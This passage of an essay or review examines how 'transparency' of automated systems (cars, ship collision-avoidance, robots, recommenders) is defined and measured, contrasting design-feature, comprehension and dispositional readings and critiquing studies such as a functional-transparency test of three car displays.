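Liu, who studies the displays of automated cars, considers the gap between perceived and actual understanding a danger in itself. In research that Liu cites, drivers of partly automated cars were sometimes unaware that the automation had disengaged. Such a driver might rate the display as highly transparent even though neither the driver nor the car was steering. Liu argues that a feeling of understanding may raise trust and acceptance but doesn't guarantee safety. Liu therefore wants to test drivers with questions that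 have right answers, such as whether the car is currently controlling its speed and its steering. Liu would still ask drivers for their impressions, since a mismatch between those and the test results can reveal which information on the display is confusing.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the products. A cook who misunderstands the oven will usually lose no more than a meal, and the manufacturer may most need to know whether she is satisfied. The navigator has to accept or refuse a turn, and being satisfied with the display doesn't protect her if she misunderstands the reason for the turn.

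### The case for starting from the user

Under the robotics principles of the EPSRC, a British research council, a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". In *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016) point out that a manufacturer could meet this wording just by putting technical documentation online. The user would then have to find, read and understand the documents, which may be too much for an elderly person with a care robot.

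Theodorou and colleagues define transparency as an always-on mechanism that reports the robot's behaviour, reliability, senses and goals, rather than as the user's understanding. But they also require the mechanism to present this information in a form that humans can understand, and nobody can check that without finding out whether people understand it.

Better disclosure can also fail to improve understanding. Liu cites an experiment in which messages explaining an automated car's failures made people accept the system more but, on most occasions, did not change their trust or understanding. A researcher who measured transparency by counting messages would still have recorded an increase.

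Safety is another argument for this definition, because operators act on what they believe, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did when they followed their chart. In an automated car, the driver may switch between driving and supervising during one trip. Liu argues that drivers must understand the display to know which role they have, and that they need this understanding before they can respond promptly and accurately to a request to take over.

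People also need different information from the same machine. A robot's developer needs raw sensor readings to calibrate it. Theodorou and colleagues cite research by Tullio in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered such readings, though they could grasp at least basic ideas about machine learning. In studies that Liu cites, newcomers to automated cars liked extra information less than experienced users did, and people who trusted the system more wanted less of it. If transparency were scored against a fixed list of what a display should show, the display would get the same score for all of these people.

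Lyons also warns about experiments in which novices use a robot briefly, since someone with a deep understanding of the robot may see it and rely on it differently. If so, a display that baffles students in a laboratory may serve trained crews well, and anyone who defines transparency as understanding has to specify whose understanding they mean.

### Whose property is it?

The main objection to this definition is that transparency is no longer a property of the product. The same collision-avoidance system would be transparent to a veteran officer but opaque to a new one. A shipping company could make the system more transparent by sending the crew on a course, without changing the screen. Lyons accepts something close to this, and names both training and the interface as ways to bring transparency into a human-robot system. A buyer who wants to know which of two products is more transparent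 would find the definition less acceptable.

The problem is worse for definitions based on what users want. By such a definition, an oven becomes more transparent to its owner when she loses interest in how it works, because she then has all the information she wants. Hein and colleagues partly answer this objection by measuring need separately from perception and by warning that a high score does not mean a better product. But given that warning, their measure cannot serve as a standard for products.

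Transparency defined as users' actual understanding can still describe a product if the users are named. Publishers name the audience for a textbook because it is readable for some people and not for others. Similarly, "transparent to qualified deck officers after one day's training" is a claim about a product, and a buyer could compare two products by testing both on such officers. Liu adds that a display is supposed to convey correct and understandable information, so a driver's misunderstanding counts against the design.

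Engineers also complain that they cannot build to a specification that depends on the user's understanding. Liu's answer is a standard test of whether a display meets a minimum requirement for what Liu calls functional transparency, which combines how correctly and how easily people understand the display. Because the test requires no driving response, designers could run it early in development. They would still need a display to test, and a poor result would show that people had misunderstood it but not how to redraw it. For that they would need some account of what to disclose, such as the SAT model.

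Experimenters who define transparency as understanding can still test whether disclosure improves it, provided that they call it disclosure.

### Overlap with situation awareness and usability

Critics can also object that the field already has terms for what this definition describes. Situation awareness covers understanding and projection, and "understandability and predictability" are close to the same two things, applied to the automation. In the international standard that Liu cites, usability consists of effectiveness, efficiency and user satisfaction, and a display that people understand correctly and quickly sounds both effective and efficient.

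Liu replies that situation awareness leaves out effort. A display that kept a driver fully aware of the situation but exhausted her would be a bad display. Liu regards understanding as a precondition for usability, because a driver must understand a request to take over before she can respond to it well, and researchers can test her understanding without waiting for the response.

The point about usability is sound, since a driver may understand the request and still fumble the controls. The point about effort is weaker, because researchers already measure mental workload, and a construct that combines it with understanding may be convenient without being new. Defining transparency as an accurate mental model, as Hein and colleagues do for actual transparency, separates it more clearly from situation awareness. A navigator can know well how the system works and still fail to notice for a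 minute that it has lost its satellite signal. But "accurate mental model" is already a clear name for this kind of understanding.

Some statistical evidence suggests that perceived transparency is distinct from related qualities. Hellmann and colleagues compared their transparency questionnaire with ratings of other qualities, including explanation quality, the system's effectiveness and overall satisfaction. The ratings were related, but not closely enough to suggest that they all measured the same thing. Users can apparently be satisfied with a recommender and still say that they do not understand it.

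## Why are the two meanings hard to separate?

The most widely cited definitions mention both the display and the user's understanding in the same sentence, so researchers can quote them to support either meaning.

### The wording of the definitions

Chen and colleagues define transparency as the "descriptive quality of an interface" that pertains to "its abilities to afford an operator's comprehension" of the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The quality belongs to the interface, but nobody can identify it without asking what it does for an operator. Because "afford" means to make possible, an interface can afford comprehension to an operator who never achieves it.

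Chen and colleagues do not keep to this wording. On the next page they write that people use automation properly when they have "awareness and understanding" of its reliability and other relevant factors, and add "(i.e., transparency)", which makes transparency the operator's understanding. In the next sentence, they write that putting the right level of information in the interface should increase transparency, so information is now a cause of transparency. A few pages later, they write that a higher level of transparency requires more information on the interface, and worry about how much the operator will have to read.

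The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee, combines this definition with Endsley's. It defines transparency as the "understandability and predictability of the system", including the AI system's "abilities to afford an operator's comprehension". The original definition attributed those abilities to the interface, but the committee attributes them to the AI system. The change could matter because a system can be easy to understand even when its interface is uninformative. For example, a collision-avoidance program that always follows the same three rules is simple, but if it runs behind a blank screen, the interface does not help the navigator understand it.

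The committee then divides transparency into two components. Display transparency "provides a real-time understanding" of the AI system's actions, while explainability provides information about the reasons for those actions, usually afterwards. But a display also provides only information, such as a red symbol or a line of text, which the operator has to understand. A table in the same chapter lists the information "needed for system transparency", which suggests that the information is a means to transparency rather than transparency itself.

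*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) lists the nouns that earlier researchers had used to describe transparency: communication, process, method, mechanism, property, emergent characteristic, explanation and quality. These are different kinds of thing. A communication happens at a particular moment, for example, whereas an interface can have a property even when nobody is looking at it.

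Roundtree and colleagues use a ninth noun, defining transparency as the "principle" of providing easy-to-use information that promotes comprehension. They use the word for the process of working out what affects transparency and how to design for it, but a companion paper from the same year uses it for the results of that process. A diagram in both papers shows understanding as one of the factors that directly affect transparency, although by their definition transparency is supposed to promote understanding.

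Researchers also disagree on how transparency relates to neighbouring terms. In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) call transparency "widely used but poorly defined" and treat it as the overarching concept, with interpretability, explainability and predictability beneath it. Roundtree and colleagues instead treat explainability as one of the influences on transparency.

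### Transparency as a disposition

Much of this makes more sense if transparency is a disposition, a tendency to produce a certain result in certain circumstances. Sugar is soluble even in the packet, although it dissolves only when put in water. Legibility is a closer comparison. It belongs to the handwriting, so a letter can be legible even in a closed drawer. But legibility can't be explained without mentioning readers, and a letter that is legible to an adult in daylight may not be legible to a child or by candlelight.

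In the same way, an interface is transparent if suitable operators, doing a given task under given conditions, would come to understand the automation by using it. The interface's transparency shows in their understanding, just as a substance's solubility shows when it dissolves. The symbols, labels and layout give the interface this disposition.

This is probably the most natural reading of "abilities to afford an operator's comprehension", and it accounts for most of the nouns on Roundtree and colleagues' list. "Quality" and "property" fit the disposition itself. "Mechanism" and "method" fit how designers produce it, and "communication", "process" and "explanation" fit what happens when somebody uses the interface. "Emergent characteristic" might reflect that the result depends on both the operator and the interface. However, the researchers who chose those words may not have been thinking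 of a disposition.

Suppose a deck officer trained on the system and a cadet who has never seen it both look at the navigator's display during the same encounter. The officer knows what "GW" and the red symbol mean, but the cadet sees only two letters and some coloured shapes, and may guess that red marks a ship in distress.

Defining transparency as a feature of the design ignores the difference between the officer and the cadet, while defining it as the user's understanding makes the screen opaque as soon as the cadet takes the officer's seat. If transparency is a disposition, the screen is transparent to trained officers and opaque to untrained cadets, even when the bridge is empty. Chen and colleagues cite research that supports this dependence on the reader. It found that people accustomed to interpreting designs interpreted them much more efficiently than people who were not.

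The dispositional reading also covers the tired navigator who looks at the red symbol and misses its meaning. The display is still transparent because an alert officer would understand it, just as a letter is still legible when its reader has lost his glasses. The veteran who knows the reason for the turn from the track alone is relying on her own knowledge, so her understanding is not evidence that the display is transparent.

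A drawback of this is that "the display is transparent" becomes an incomplete statement, like "the shop is near". As with a comprehension definition, a complete statement has to specify the users and their training, because almost any output is transparent to someone with enough time to study it. It also has to specify the facts the display conveys and the circumstances, such as "the reason for a turn, in heavy traffic, within ten seconds".

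### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about the word "opaque". In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) discussed simulations that perform too many calculations, too fast, for any person to check. He defined a process as epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time *t* if X does not know, at *t*, all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge about it. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

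How opaque a system is depends on the person and the time. A collision-avoidance system might become less opaque to a navigator after she reads the manual, while the engineer who built it found it clear all along. The details that are relevant can also vary from person to person. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a certain step and another finds it too trivial to include.

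*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) concludes from this definition that a computing system is opaque only to someone, never in itself. Zednik adds that people with different jobs need different knowledge. For example, a bank teller using software that estimates the risk of a loan must know what the inputs and the output stand for, while an engineer who wants to improve the software must know about the variables in between.

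Humphreys's definition of opacity concerns only what a person knows, so it is the counterpart of a comprehension definition of transparency and has some of the same weaknesses. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, notes that if relevance depended on the person's interests, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked. The same problem arises for transparency when the owner of the smart oven loses interest in it.

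Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. On his account, the harder it is for people to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise, the more opaque the method is. Opacity is then a feature of the method, and methods can be compared by how opaque they are. When nobody has said to whom a method is opaque, he suggests assuming a person, or a scientist, of average abilities. A designer of ship's displays could likewise assume an average qualified officer.

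Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from people's limitations. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts a possible example from Alvarado and Humphreys, who argue that a system's internal representations may have features that correspond to no familiar concept in language. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque to users without the right skills from systems that no human, user or developer, may be able to understand.

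This objection is compatible with the dispositional reading. A system can be opaque because of how it is built, even though "opaque" means hard for people to understand, just as sugar dissolves because of its own structure, even though solubility is defined by what happens in water. For designers, the objection means that if nobody can explain why a system advises a turn, changing the colours and labels on the screen will not explain it either.

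### A claim that cannot fail

The claim that transparency improves understanding is true by definition if transparency means understanding, but it may be false if transparency means disclosure.

In the summary of their report, the National Academies write that real-time transparency is "critical for supporting understanding and predictability of AI systems". Their glossary defines transparency as understandability and predictability, so they come close to the empty claim that predictability is critical for supporting predictability. The committee presumably meant that systems should show operators the information they need to understand and predict what the systems do. That is sensible advice, and an experiment could show that it fails in a particular case.

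Treating transparency as a disposition does not remove the difficulty. If a transparent display is one that tends to produce understanding in suitable users, then it is true by definition that transparent displays tend to help suitable users understand. Saying "the officers understood the turn because the display was transparent" therefore explains little. It is similarly uninformative when a candidate for a medical degree in a Molière comedy says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep.

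Researchers can still test which features make a display transparent, and to whom. They could ask whether marking the oncoming ship in red helps officers understand the reason for a turn, and whether it works as well for cadets. They then learn from the results whether the display is transparent, whereas under a design-feature definition they decide this beforehand, when they choose what to put on the screen.

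Confusion arises when a writer uses one meaning for the evidence and the other for the conclusion. A National Academies book describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which performance improved with higher levels of transparency. Those levels were amounts of on-screen information about plans for unmanned vehicles, so the experiment showed that adding information helped. A reader who looks up "transparency" in the book's glossary, however, could easily conclude that making the system more understandable had helped. Better understanding may well be the reason performance improved, but that needs its own evidence.

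### Training without a new display

Training shows most clearly that the two meanings differ, because it can raise understanding without changing the display. Lyons counts it as an opportunity to "inject transparency", and expects practice with a robot, in staged exercises or on the job, to teach people about its tasks, its surroundings and how it works with a team. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a short review of research on robots that share control with people, also lists training as a way to improve transparency. Roundtree and colleagues list it as one of three common design methods for transparency, but note that most studies of large robot groups trained people only to use the system and did not compare kinds of training.

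A supporter of design-feature definitions could reply that manuals and briefings also disclose information, only earlier. The National Academies describe a disagreement about when to provide it. Some researchers expect that AI systems that keep learning will change enough to make operators' training outdated, so they want the display to show more information during operations. Others, including the researcher Miller, think operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system as it works. These researchers would provide the information beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings.

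A briefing can reasonably be counted as disclosure, and this covers any fact an instructor can state, such as the meaning of the red symbol, but it covers practice less well. Chen and colleagues cite research in which chess experts could draw on remembered patterns and search strategies that novices lacked, though both saw the same board. Similarly, a navigator who has worked through two hundred simulated encounters may read the screen faster and more accurately than she did at the start, though no one has told her a new fact.

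If transparency is a disposition, the effect of training is less obvious because it depends on whom the display is said to be transparent to. If it is transparent to trained officers, the course only adds the cadet to the group that can read it. But the course can make it true that the display is transparent to this particular crew, even though the display stays the same, just as a locksmith can change a lock so that a key no longer opens the door without altering the key. Lyons's phrase is defensible in that sense, but a manufacturer could not take credit for the improvement.

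### Information that adds nothing

The display can also change while understanding stays the same. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports an experiment with the simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a screen, and answered questions that tested their awareness of it. The fullest version of the screen drew auras around some icons to show how uncertain the robot was about its information. The auras added no benefit over the next fullest version, and the researchers suggested that people did not need this detail to stay aware of the robot in that task.

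The auras made the robot more transparent if transparency is a feature of the design, but there is no sign that they did if it is the user's comprehension. The result also fits the dispositional reading, but only for the facts the questions covered, because a person might have learned from the auras when to doubt the robot without scoring any higher.

Chen and colleagues describe a comparable result from air traffic control. Colours and symbols showing uncertainty about the environment were useful, but adding the aircraft's projected paths did not make people significantly more accurate.

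### Levels named after states of mind

The SAT model makes it particularly easy to confuse the two meanings, because its levels of information are modelled on Endsley's levels of awareness. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues say that level 1 information assists perception, level 2 supports comprehension and level 3 assists projection. "Level 2" can therefore refer to the reasons on a screen or to the comprehension in somebody's mind. In reporting the supply-robot experiment, the researchers refer to the participants' "SAT 1 SA", which attaches the name of a display level to a person's situation awareness (SA). The National Academies use "SA transparency level 1" for a display.

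In the founding report, Chen and colleagues warn against confusing their levels with Endsley's. Endsley's levels concern what goes on in a person's mind, whereas theirs concern what the person needs in order to understand the agent.

The supply robot shows why the warning matters. People understood the robot's reasoning significantly better when the screen also included predictions (level 3) than when it stopped at reasons (level 2). If each level of information produced only its matching level of awareness, adding predictions would have improved only people's ability to project. Perhaps seeing the time or supplies an action would use made it clearer why the robot had chosen it. The researchers could discover the improvement in understanding only because they tested awareness separately, rather than assuming that a level 2 screen produces level 2 awareness.

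### Is it enough to describe the experiment?

An experimenter might find this distinction pedantic. Scientists often use an operational definition, which states what they varied and measured, without settling what the word itself means. If readers know exactly what was on the screens, it may not matter what anyone calls it.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* calls transparency a "work design principle", but the definitions it quotes include the National Academies' "real-time understanding". The experimenters compared two screens. The low-transparency screen showed the weight the automated adviser gave to each of the vehicles' capabilities, such as fuel consumption. The high-transparency screen added the environmental factors used by the adviser and their projected effects on each plan. The experimenters measured how accurately 131 students accepted good advice and rejected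 bad advice. This comparison could have shown the claim in the title to be false, whichever definition the paper had quoted.

A clear procedure can still fail to measure transparency. Kaber's *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* adopts Chen and colleagues' definition and compares three versions of a drone's control screen. The enhanced version highlighted abnormal readings, made the suggested solution to each alarm stand out, measured distances automatically and had better organised menus. As a preliminary check that the versions differed in transparency, three experts rated them against general usability rules. The enhanced version satisfied all of the rules, the baseline 67% and a degraded version 22%.

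The 48 participants then answered questions while they flew the missions, and got 95%, 91% and 82% right with the three versions. The questions included the drone's current speed and the number of "Delete" options in a menu. The enhanced screen helped, but a person can know how many options a menu contains without understanding what the automation is doing or why.

An operational definition of transparency can also include the results that transparency is meant to produce. Roundtree and colleagues had people supervise four groups of 200 simulated drones, using either a display of every drone or an abstract display of each group. The researchers judged which display was more transparent by the operators' comprehension, the usability of the interface and how well people and drones performed together. They concluded that the abstract display "provided better transparency" because people with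 different abilities performed about equally well with it and it promoted better performance overall. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), the same researchers combined the two displays with two decision-making programs for the drones and found that no single combination provided the best transparency.

They are open about this method, which is a reasonable way to choose a display. But the abstract display got its ranking partly because people performed well with it, so nobody can cite the ranking as evidence that transparency improves performance. The students' experiment can support such a claim, because the experimenters fixed the level of transparency before anyone made a decision. A reviewer who put both studies under the heading "effects of transparency" would be combining a measure of what was on a screen with a measure of how well people did.

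## How is each kind of transparency measured?

Researchers can examine what the navigator's screen shows, test what she has learned from it, or ask her how well she thinks she understands it. These measures can give conflicting results even for the same display.

### Inventories of displayed information

To take an inventory, a researcher lists the facts a display should show and checks which appear. For the collision-avoidance system, the list might include the proposed turn, the reason for it and the predicted distance at closest approach. The researcher can work from drawings before anyone has built the system or trained a crew.

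Evaluators of automated cars use similar lists. Schömig and colleagues published a checklist in 2020 for experts who assess the cars' displays, which is included in the collection *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human–Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*. Experimenters often record transparency as the version of the system each person saw. Liu describes a driving study with two settings, "detailed" and "less", which differed in how much information and how many examples people received beforehand.

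Inventories are good at finding information that a display leaves out. *Transparency Assessment on Level 2 Automated Vehicle HMIs* (Liu, Figalová and Bengler, 2022) examined the displays of a BMW 3 Series, a Tesla Model 3 and a VW Passat. All three cars have Level 2 automation, which can control speed and steering together while the driver supervises. The researchers numbered the icons on each display and identified which ones answered particular questions. Neither the BMW nor the VW display had an icon showing whether the driver could switch on the combined control. A researcher who only tested drivers would have seen wrong answers without knowing that the display lacked this information.

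The number of icons is a poor guide to how well drivers will understand them. The VW display had four icons showing that the car was controlling its speed, while the Tesla's had one, and more participants picked out at least one correct icon on the VW. But an inventory would also count two VW icons that some participants misunderstood. One was for a lane assistant that steps in only when the car is about to cross the lane marking, and some participants took it to mean that the car was steering itself. The other was a small picture of a car that appeared whether or not the system had detected a vehicle ahead, and some participants took it as a sign that the system had detected one.

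Experts can also judge the quality of what a system discloses. The Explanation Goodness Checklist, by Hoffman and colleagues, is a set of yes-or-no questions for researchers or specialists, such as whether an explanation is understandable and complete. Hein and colleagues object that transparency comes in degrees and that users may disagree with the experts.

### Questions with right answers

To test understanding, a researcher needs questions whose answers can be checked against the facts. On a ship's bridge, for example, the researcher might ask the user which ship is the reason for a turn, then check the answer against the system's log.

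A correct answer doesn't show that the user learned it from the display. The veteran officer would get this question right after seeing only the proposed track. To measure how much the displayed reasons helped, the researcher can show similar officers a version without them, ask the same question and compare the scores. Guessing also raises scores, especially on yes-or-no questions. Liu, Figalová and Bengler let participants answer "Uncertain", which reduces guessing only if people who don't know the answer are willing to choose that option.

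The questions also have to be about the automation, unlike Kaber's question about the number of options in a menu. Liu, Figalová and Bengler drew on expert opinion and earlier research to decide what a driver supervising Level 2 automation must know, and arrived at five questions:

- Is the car controlling its speed?
- Is it controlling its steering?
- Has it detected the vehicle in front?
- Has it detected the lane markings?
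- Can the driver switch on the automation that controls both speed and steering?

A car that lets its driver do other things during the trip would need different questions, because she would have different responsibilities.

Researchers can also ask people to predict what the automation will do. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted the future state of a swarm of robots from one of four displays. Predictions of the swarm's spatial qualities were most accurate with two of the displays, one showing every robot's position and heading and the other summarising the swarm as an ellipse. The ellipse discloses far less, so an inventory of what each display discloses would not have ranked both highest. People can sometimes predict what a system will do without knowing why, so prediction tasks can miss gaps in their understanding.

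Two tests of the same understanding may give different results. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) explained to people an agent's reward function, the rule that determines how much reward the agent receives in each situation and therefore how it behaves. The explanations simplified the rule by grouping situations together, and some distorted it more than others. The researchers measured understanding in two ways, one based on the features that earn reward and the other on the agent's policy, meaning the behaviour that the rule produces. In a grid navigation task, both measures were related to how much the explanation distorted the rule. In a task about collecting coloured samples, which needed more complicated graphics, only the feature-based measure was.

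Sanneman and colleagues add that few of the tests of understanding used in explainable AI have been validated in experiments with people. They consider methods from situation-awareness research better established.

### Freezing the simulation

The best known of those methods is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley published in 1995. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator about the situation at that moment. The experimenter then checks the operator's answers against the simulator's records.

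Suppose the freeze comes just after the collision-avoidance system proposes its turn. The experimenter could ask the navigator what course the system proposed (perception), which ship it was trying to avoid (comprehension) and how far apart the ships would pass (projection). These questions test her awareness of the automation. If the experimenter asked only where the other ships were, she might answer perfectly because she had looked out of the window, and her score would be a poor measure of the system's transparency.

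*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, identified 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. Probes such as SAGAT had the most evidence of validity, although the reviews also raised concerns about their usability. For explainable AI, Sanneman and colleagues recommend questions in the style of SAGAT but note that these are hard to write for something as abstract as a reward function.

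SAGAT depends partly on memory. A navigator who knows where to find the predicted distance may not bother to remember it, and will then get the question wrong when the screen goes blank. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compares SAGAT with SPAM, a method in which the displays stay visible and the experimenter times the answers. Both methods measure what a person knows at one moment. To test the navigator's mental model, the experimenter would have to ask about situations not on the screen, such as what the system would do if it lost its satellite signal.

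Good task performance is only weak evidence that an operator knew what was going on, so it is a poor substitute for asking questions that test understanding. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance.

### Functional transparency

Liu, Figalová and Bengler combined how accurately and how quickly drivers understand a display into a single score, which they call functional transparency. They included speed because a driver who needs a minute to make sense of a display may understand it too late. They wanted drivers to learn, with little effort, what the automation is doing and which functions they can use.

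In their test, the driver sees a picture of a display and chooses "Yes, I understand" or "No, I do not understand" as fast as possible. She then answers the five questions. If she chose "No", her score is 0. Otherwise it is:

Functional transparency = AU × (1 − TNPU / TNPUmax)

AU (actual understandability) is the share of the questions that the user answers correctly. TNPU (time needed for perceived understandability) is how long she took to say that she understood, not counting the time she spends answering the questions. TNPUmax is the longest TNPU that the researchers recorded for the group of displays they were testing.

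Suppose the longest time was 20 seconds. A driver who takes 6 seconds and gets four of the five questions right has an AU of 0.8 and scores 0.8 × (1 − 6/20), or 0.56. A more careful driver takes 16 seconds and gets everything right, but scores only 1.0 × (1 − 16/20), or 0.20. The table adds a hasty driver and shows how all three scores change if someone slower takes part.

| Driver | Correct answers | Time | Score if maximum is 20 s | Score if maximum is 40 s | Score if maximum is 60 s |
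|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 4 of 5 | 6 s | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Careful | 5 of 5 | 16 s | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Hasty | 2 of 5 | 2 s | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Speed can easily outweigh accuracy. With a maximum of 20 seconds, the hasty driver scores higher than the careful one despite getting three answers wrong. Someone who said "Yes" after two seconds and then tossed a coin for each answer would score 0.45 on average.

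The scores also depend on who else takes the test. Adding one participant who takes 40 seconds raises the quick driver's score from 0.56 to 0.68, although her performance and the display are unchanged. If the slowest participant takes more than 56 seconds, the careful driver scores higher than the quick one. If the two drivers were using different displays, one slow participant could therefore reverse which display looked more transparent. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same maximum time. Researchers could avoid this problem by fixing the maximum in advance, perhaps at the time a driver would have to respond on the road.

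The zero for "No" is harder to defend as a measure of safety, because a driver who knows she doesn't understand the display scores lower than the hasty driver, who wrongly believes she does. The first driver can slow down or take the wheel, but the hasty driver sees no reason to do either.

### The study of three car displays

Liu, Figalová and Bengler tried the score in an online survey of 33 people. Each participant saw ten still images, chosen at random from 33 that showed each of the three cars' displays in eleven situations. Sixteen participants had used driving assistance sometimes or regularly in the past year, and the researchers classed the other seventeen as novices. After each image, participants also rated how easy the display was to understand on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the averages.

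| Display | Experienced: score | Experienced: self-rating | Novice: score | Novice: self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Tesla | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| VW | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

The display's brand had no significant effect on the score. The researchers suggest that all three displays were hard to understand and too similar to each other. That is possible, but 33 people may also have been too few to reveal a modest difference.

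Experienced participants scored about 0.12 higher than novices on the BMW display, 0.14 higher on the VW and 0.06 higher on the Tesla, where the difference was not significant. The researchers take the effect of experience as a sign that the score is valid, since people who have used such systems ought to understand them better. But the experienced participants may simply have decided faster, and the combined score does not show whether they also got more answers right.

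The paper reports χ²(1) = 9.64 and p = 0.02 for this effect, but these figures are inconsistent. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which here means the number of terms the researchers removed from their statistical model to see whether it fitted worse. With one degree of freedom, 9.64 gives a p-value of about 0.002. A p-value of 0.02 fits three degrees of freedom, so perhaps the researchers removed the term for experience together with the two terms that let its effect vary by brand. If so, the test covers more than a general advantage for experienced drivers, though the result is significant either way.

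Another check gave the score less support. At the end of the survey, participants pointed out the icons they had used to answer the questions. The higher-scoring half were not significantly more likely to pick at least one correct icon for any of the four questions that the researchers could check on all three displays. However, they picked more of the correct icons for some questions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they relied on several sources of information.

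### Does the score match what people say?

Self-ratings were higher than functional transparency for every display and both groups. This does not show that the participants were overconfident, because the two numbers are not directly comparable. The careful driver in the worked example answered everything correctly and could truthfully give the display full marks, yet she scored 0.20. Testing for overconfidence would require comparing self-ratings with the share of correct answers alone.

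Novices rated the BMW and Tesla displays as slightly easier to understand than experienced participants did, but scored lower on both displays. For the VW display, novices gave lower ratings and also scored lower.

The correlation between self-ratings and scores was weak, at 0.25, where 1 would mean that both ranked everything in the same order. The researchers report a p-value below 0.0001, which is only possible for a correlation of this size if they counted all 330 responses as independent. But each of the 33 participants gave ten responses, and with 33 independent observations the p-value would be about 0.16. The researchers take the correlation as support for the score's validity, but also conclude that participants' perceived understanding was "detached" from their actual understanding. A correlation of 0.25 fits the second conclusion better.

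Still images are also much easier to study than a moving car, where the automation can switch on and off. In later simulator experiments, Liu looked for signs of mental effort that could be recorded continuously, to replace the single reaction time. He compared three displays designed to differ in how easy they were to understand. Brain activity did not differ significantly between them in a study with twelve participants, but heart-rate variability and skin conductance did. However, these signals may also reflect the effort of driving.

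Drivers' behaviour in the simulator also gave evidence of what they understood. Some believed that the automation was steering when it was only on standby, so they left the wheel alone and the car drifted from the centre of the lane. The drift revealed their misunderstanding without anyone having to question them, although a car can also drift because its driver is tired.

### Ratings of perceived transparency

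Ratings take much less work than tests. Research on situation awareness uses both. *Situation awareness measurement*, by Salmon and colleagues, lists SAGAT, which is a test, alongside SART, in which people rate their own awareness.

Studies of recommender systems often measure transparency by having users rate a single statement. Hellmann and colleagues cite "I understood why the items were recommended to me" as a frequent choice. A study of an art recommender used two statements, about why the system had recommended the artworks and what it based its recommendations on. For automated cars, Choi and Ji, whom Liu cites, used three statements, all about whether the car behaves consistently and whether the user can predict it. A passenger who can predict that her car will brake at every junction, but has no idea why, would rate its transparency high on Choi and Ji's statements and low on statements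 like those used for recommender systems.

Hellmann and colleagues wanted their questionnaire to cover more of the system. They began with 92 statements and kept 13. A statistical analysis confirmed that these fall into four distinct groups: input (the data the system uses), functionality (how it works), output (why its suggestions suit the user) and interaction (how to change them). A designer can therefore learn, for example, that users feel they know what data the system uses but not how to change its suggestions.

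But the ratings also seem to reflect whether people like what they get. Users who thought the recommendations were accurate gave higher ratings for output. So did users who thought well of the explanations, but the researchers found no separate effect of explanations after accounting for perceived accuracy and other factors. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that a recommendation is easier to understand if it suits the user. It's also possible that people don't ask why a system has suggested a film they want to watch, and so feel that they understand the suggestion. The study can't settle this, because everyone used a real service and the researchers varied nothing about it. Hellmann and colleagues also warn that people may overstate their understanding, from overconfidence or to make a good impression, and recommend comparing the ratings with tests of actual understanding.

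### The TechTra Scales

Researchers have often created their own transparency ratings for a single experiment, which makes the results hard to compare. The TechTra Scales, which Hein and colleagues published in 2026, are meant to work for any technology. TechTra-P measures how much transparency users perceive, and TechTra-N measures how much they need.

Each has ten statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements begin "It seems transparent to me" on the perception scale and "It should be transparent to me" on the need scale. The endings are the same on both, and cover these topics:

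- how the product works
- why it behaves as it does
- how to use it
- how accurate it is
- what its behaviour is based on
- what personal data it uses
- what it is doing now
- what it will do next
- how it helps users reach their goals
- how much they can trust it

Because the endings match, a designer can subtract one rating from the other for each topic.

In the first of three studies, 191 people rated their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot on a draft of 21 statements. Hein and colleagues chose the final ten based on statistical properties and participants' comments. They dropped both statements about errors, for example, partly because a user who has never seen an error would struggle to answer them. People perceived the washing machine as the most transparent and the chatbot as the least, and they needed transparency most from the chatbot. Perception and need were not significantly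 correlated, which supports measuring them separately. Perceived transparency had a moderate correlation of 0.40 with liking the technology.

In the second study, 23 professionals who design or test products for users tried the scales. They found the scales easy to use, with an average rating of 6.04 out of 7, and were fairly willing to adopt them (5.26). Nine commented that the ratings gave too little insight into users' reasons, so Hein and colleagues added open questions, such as what exactly users want to be transparent.

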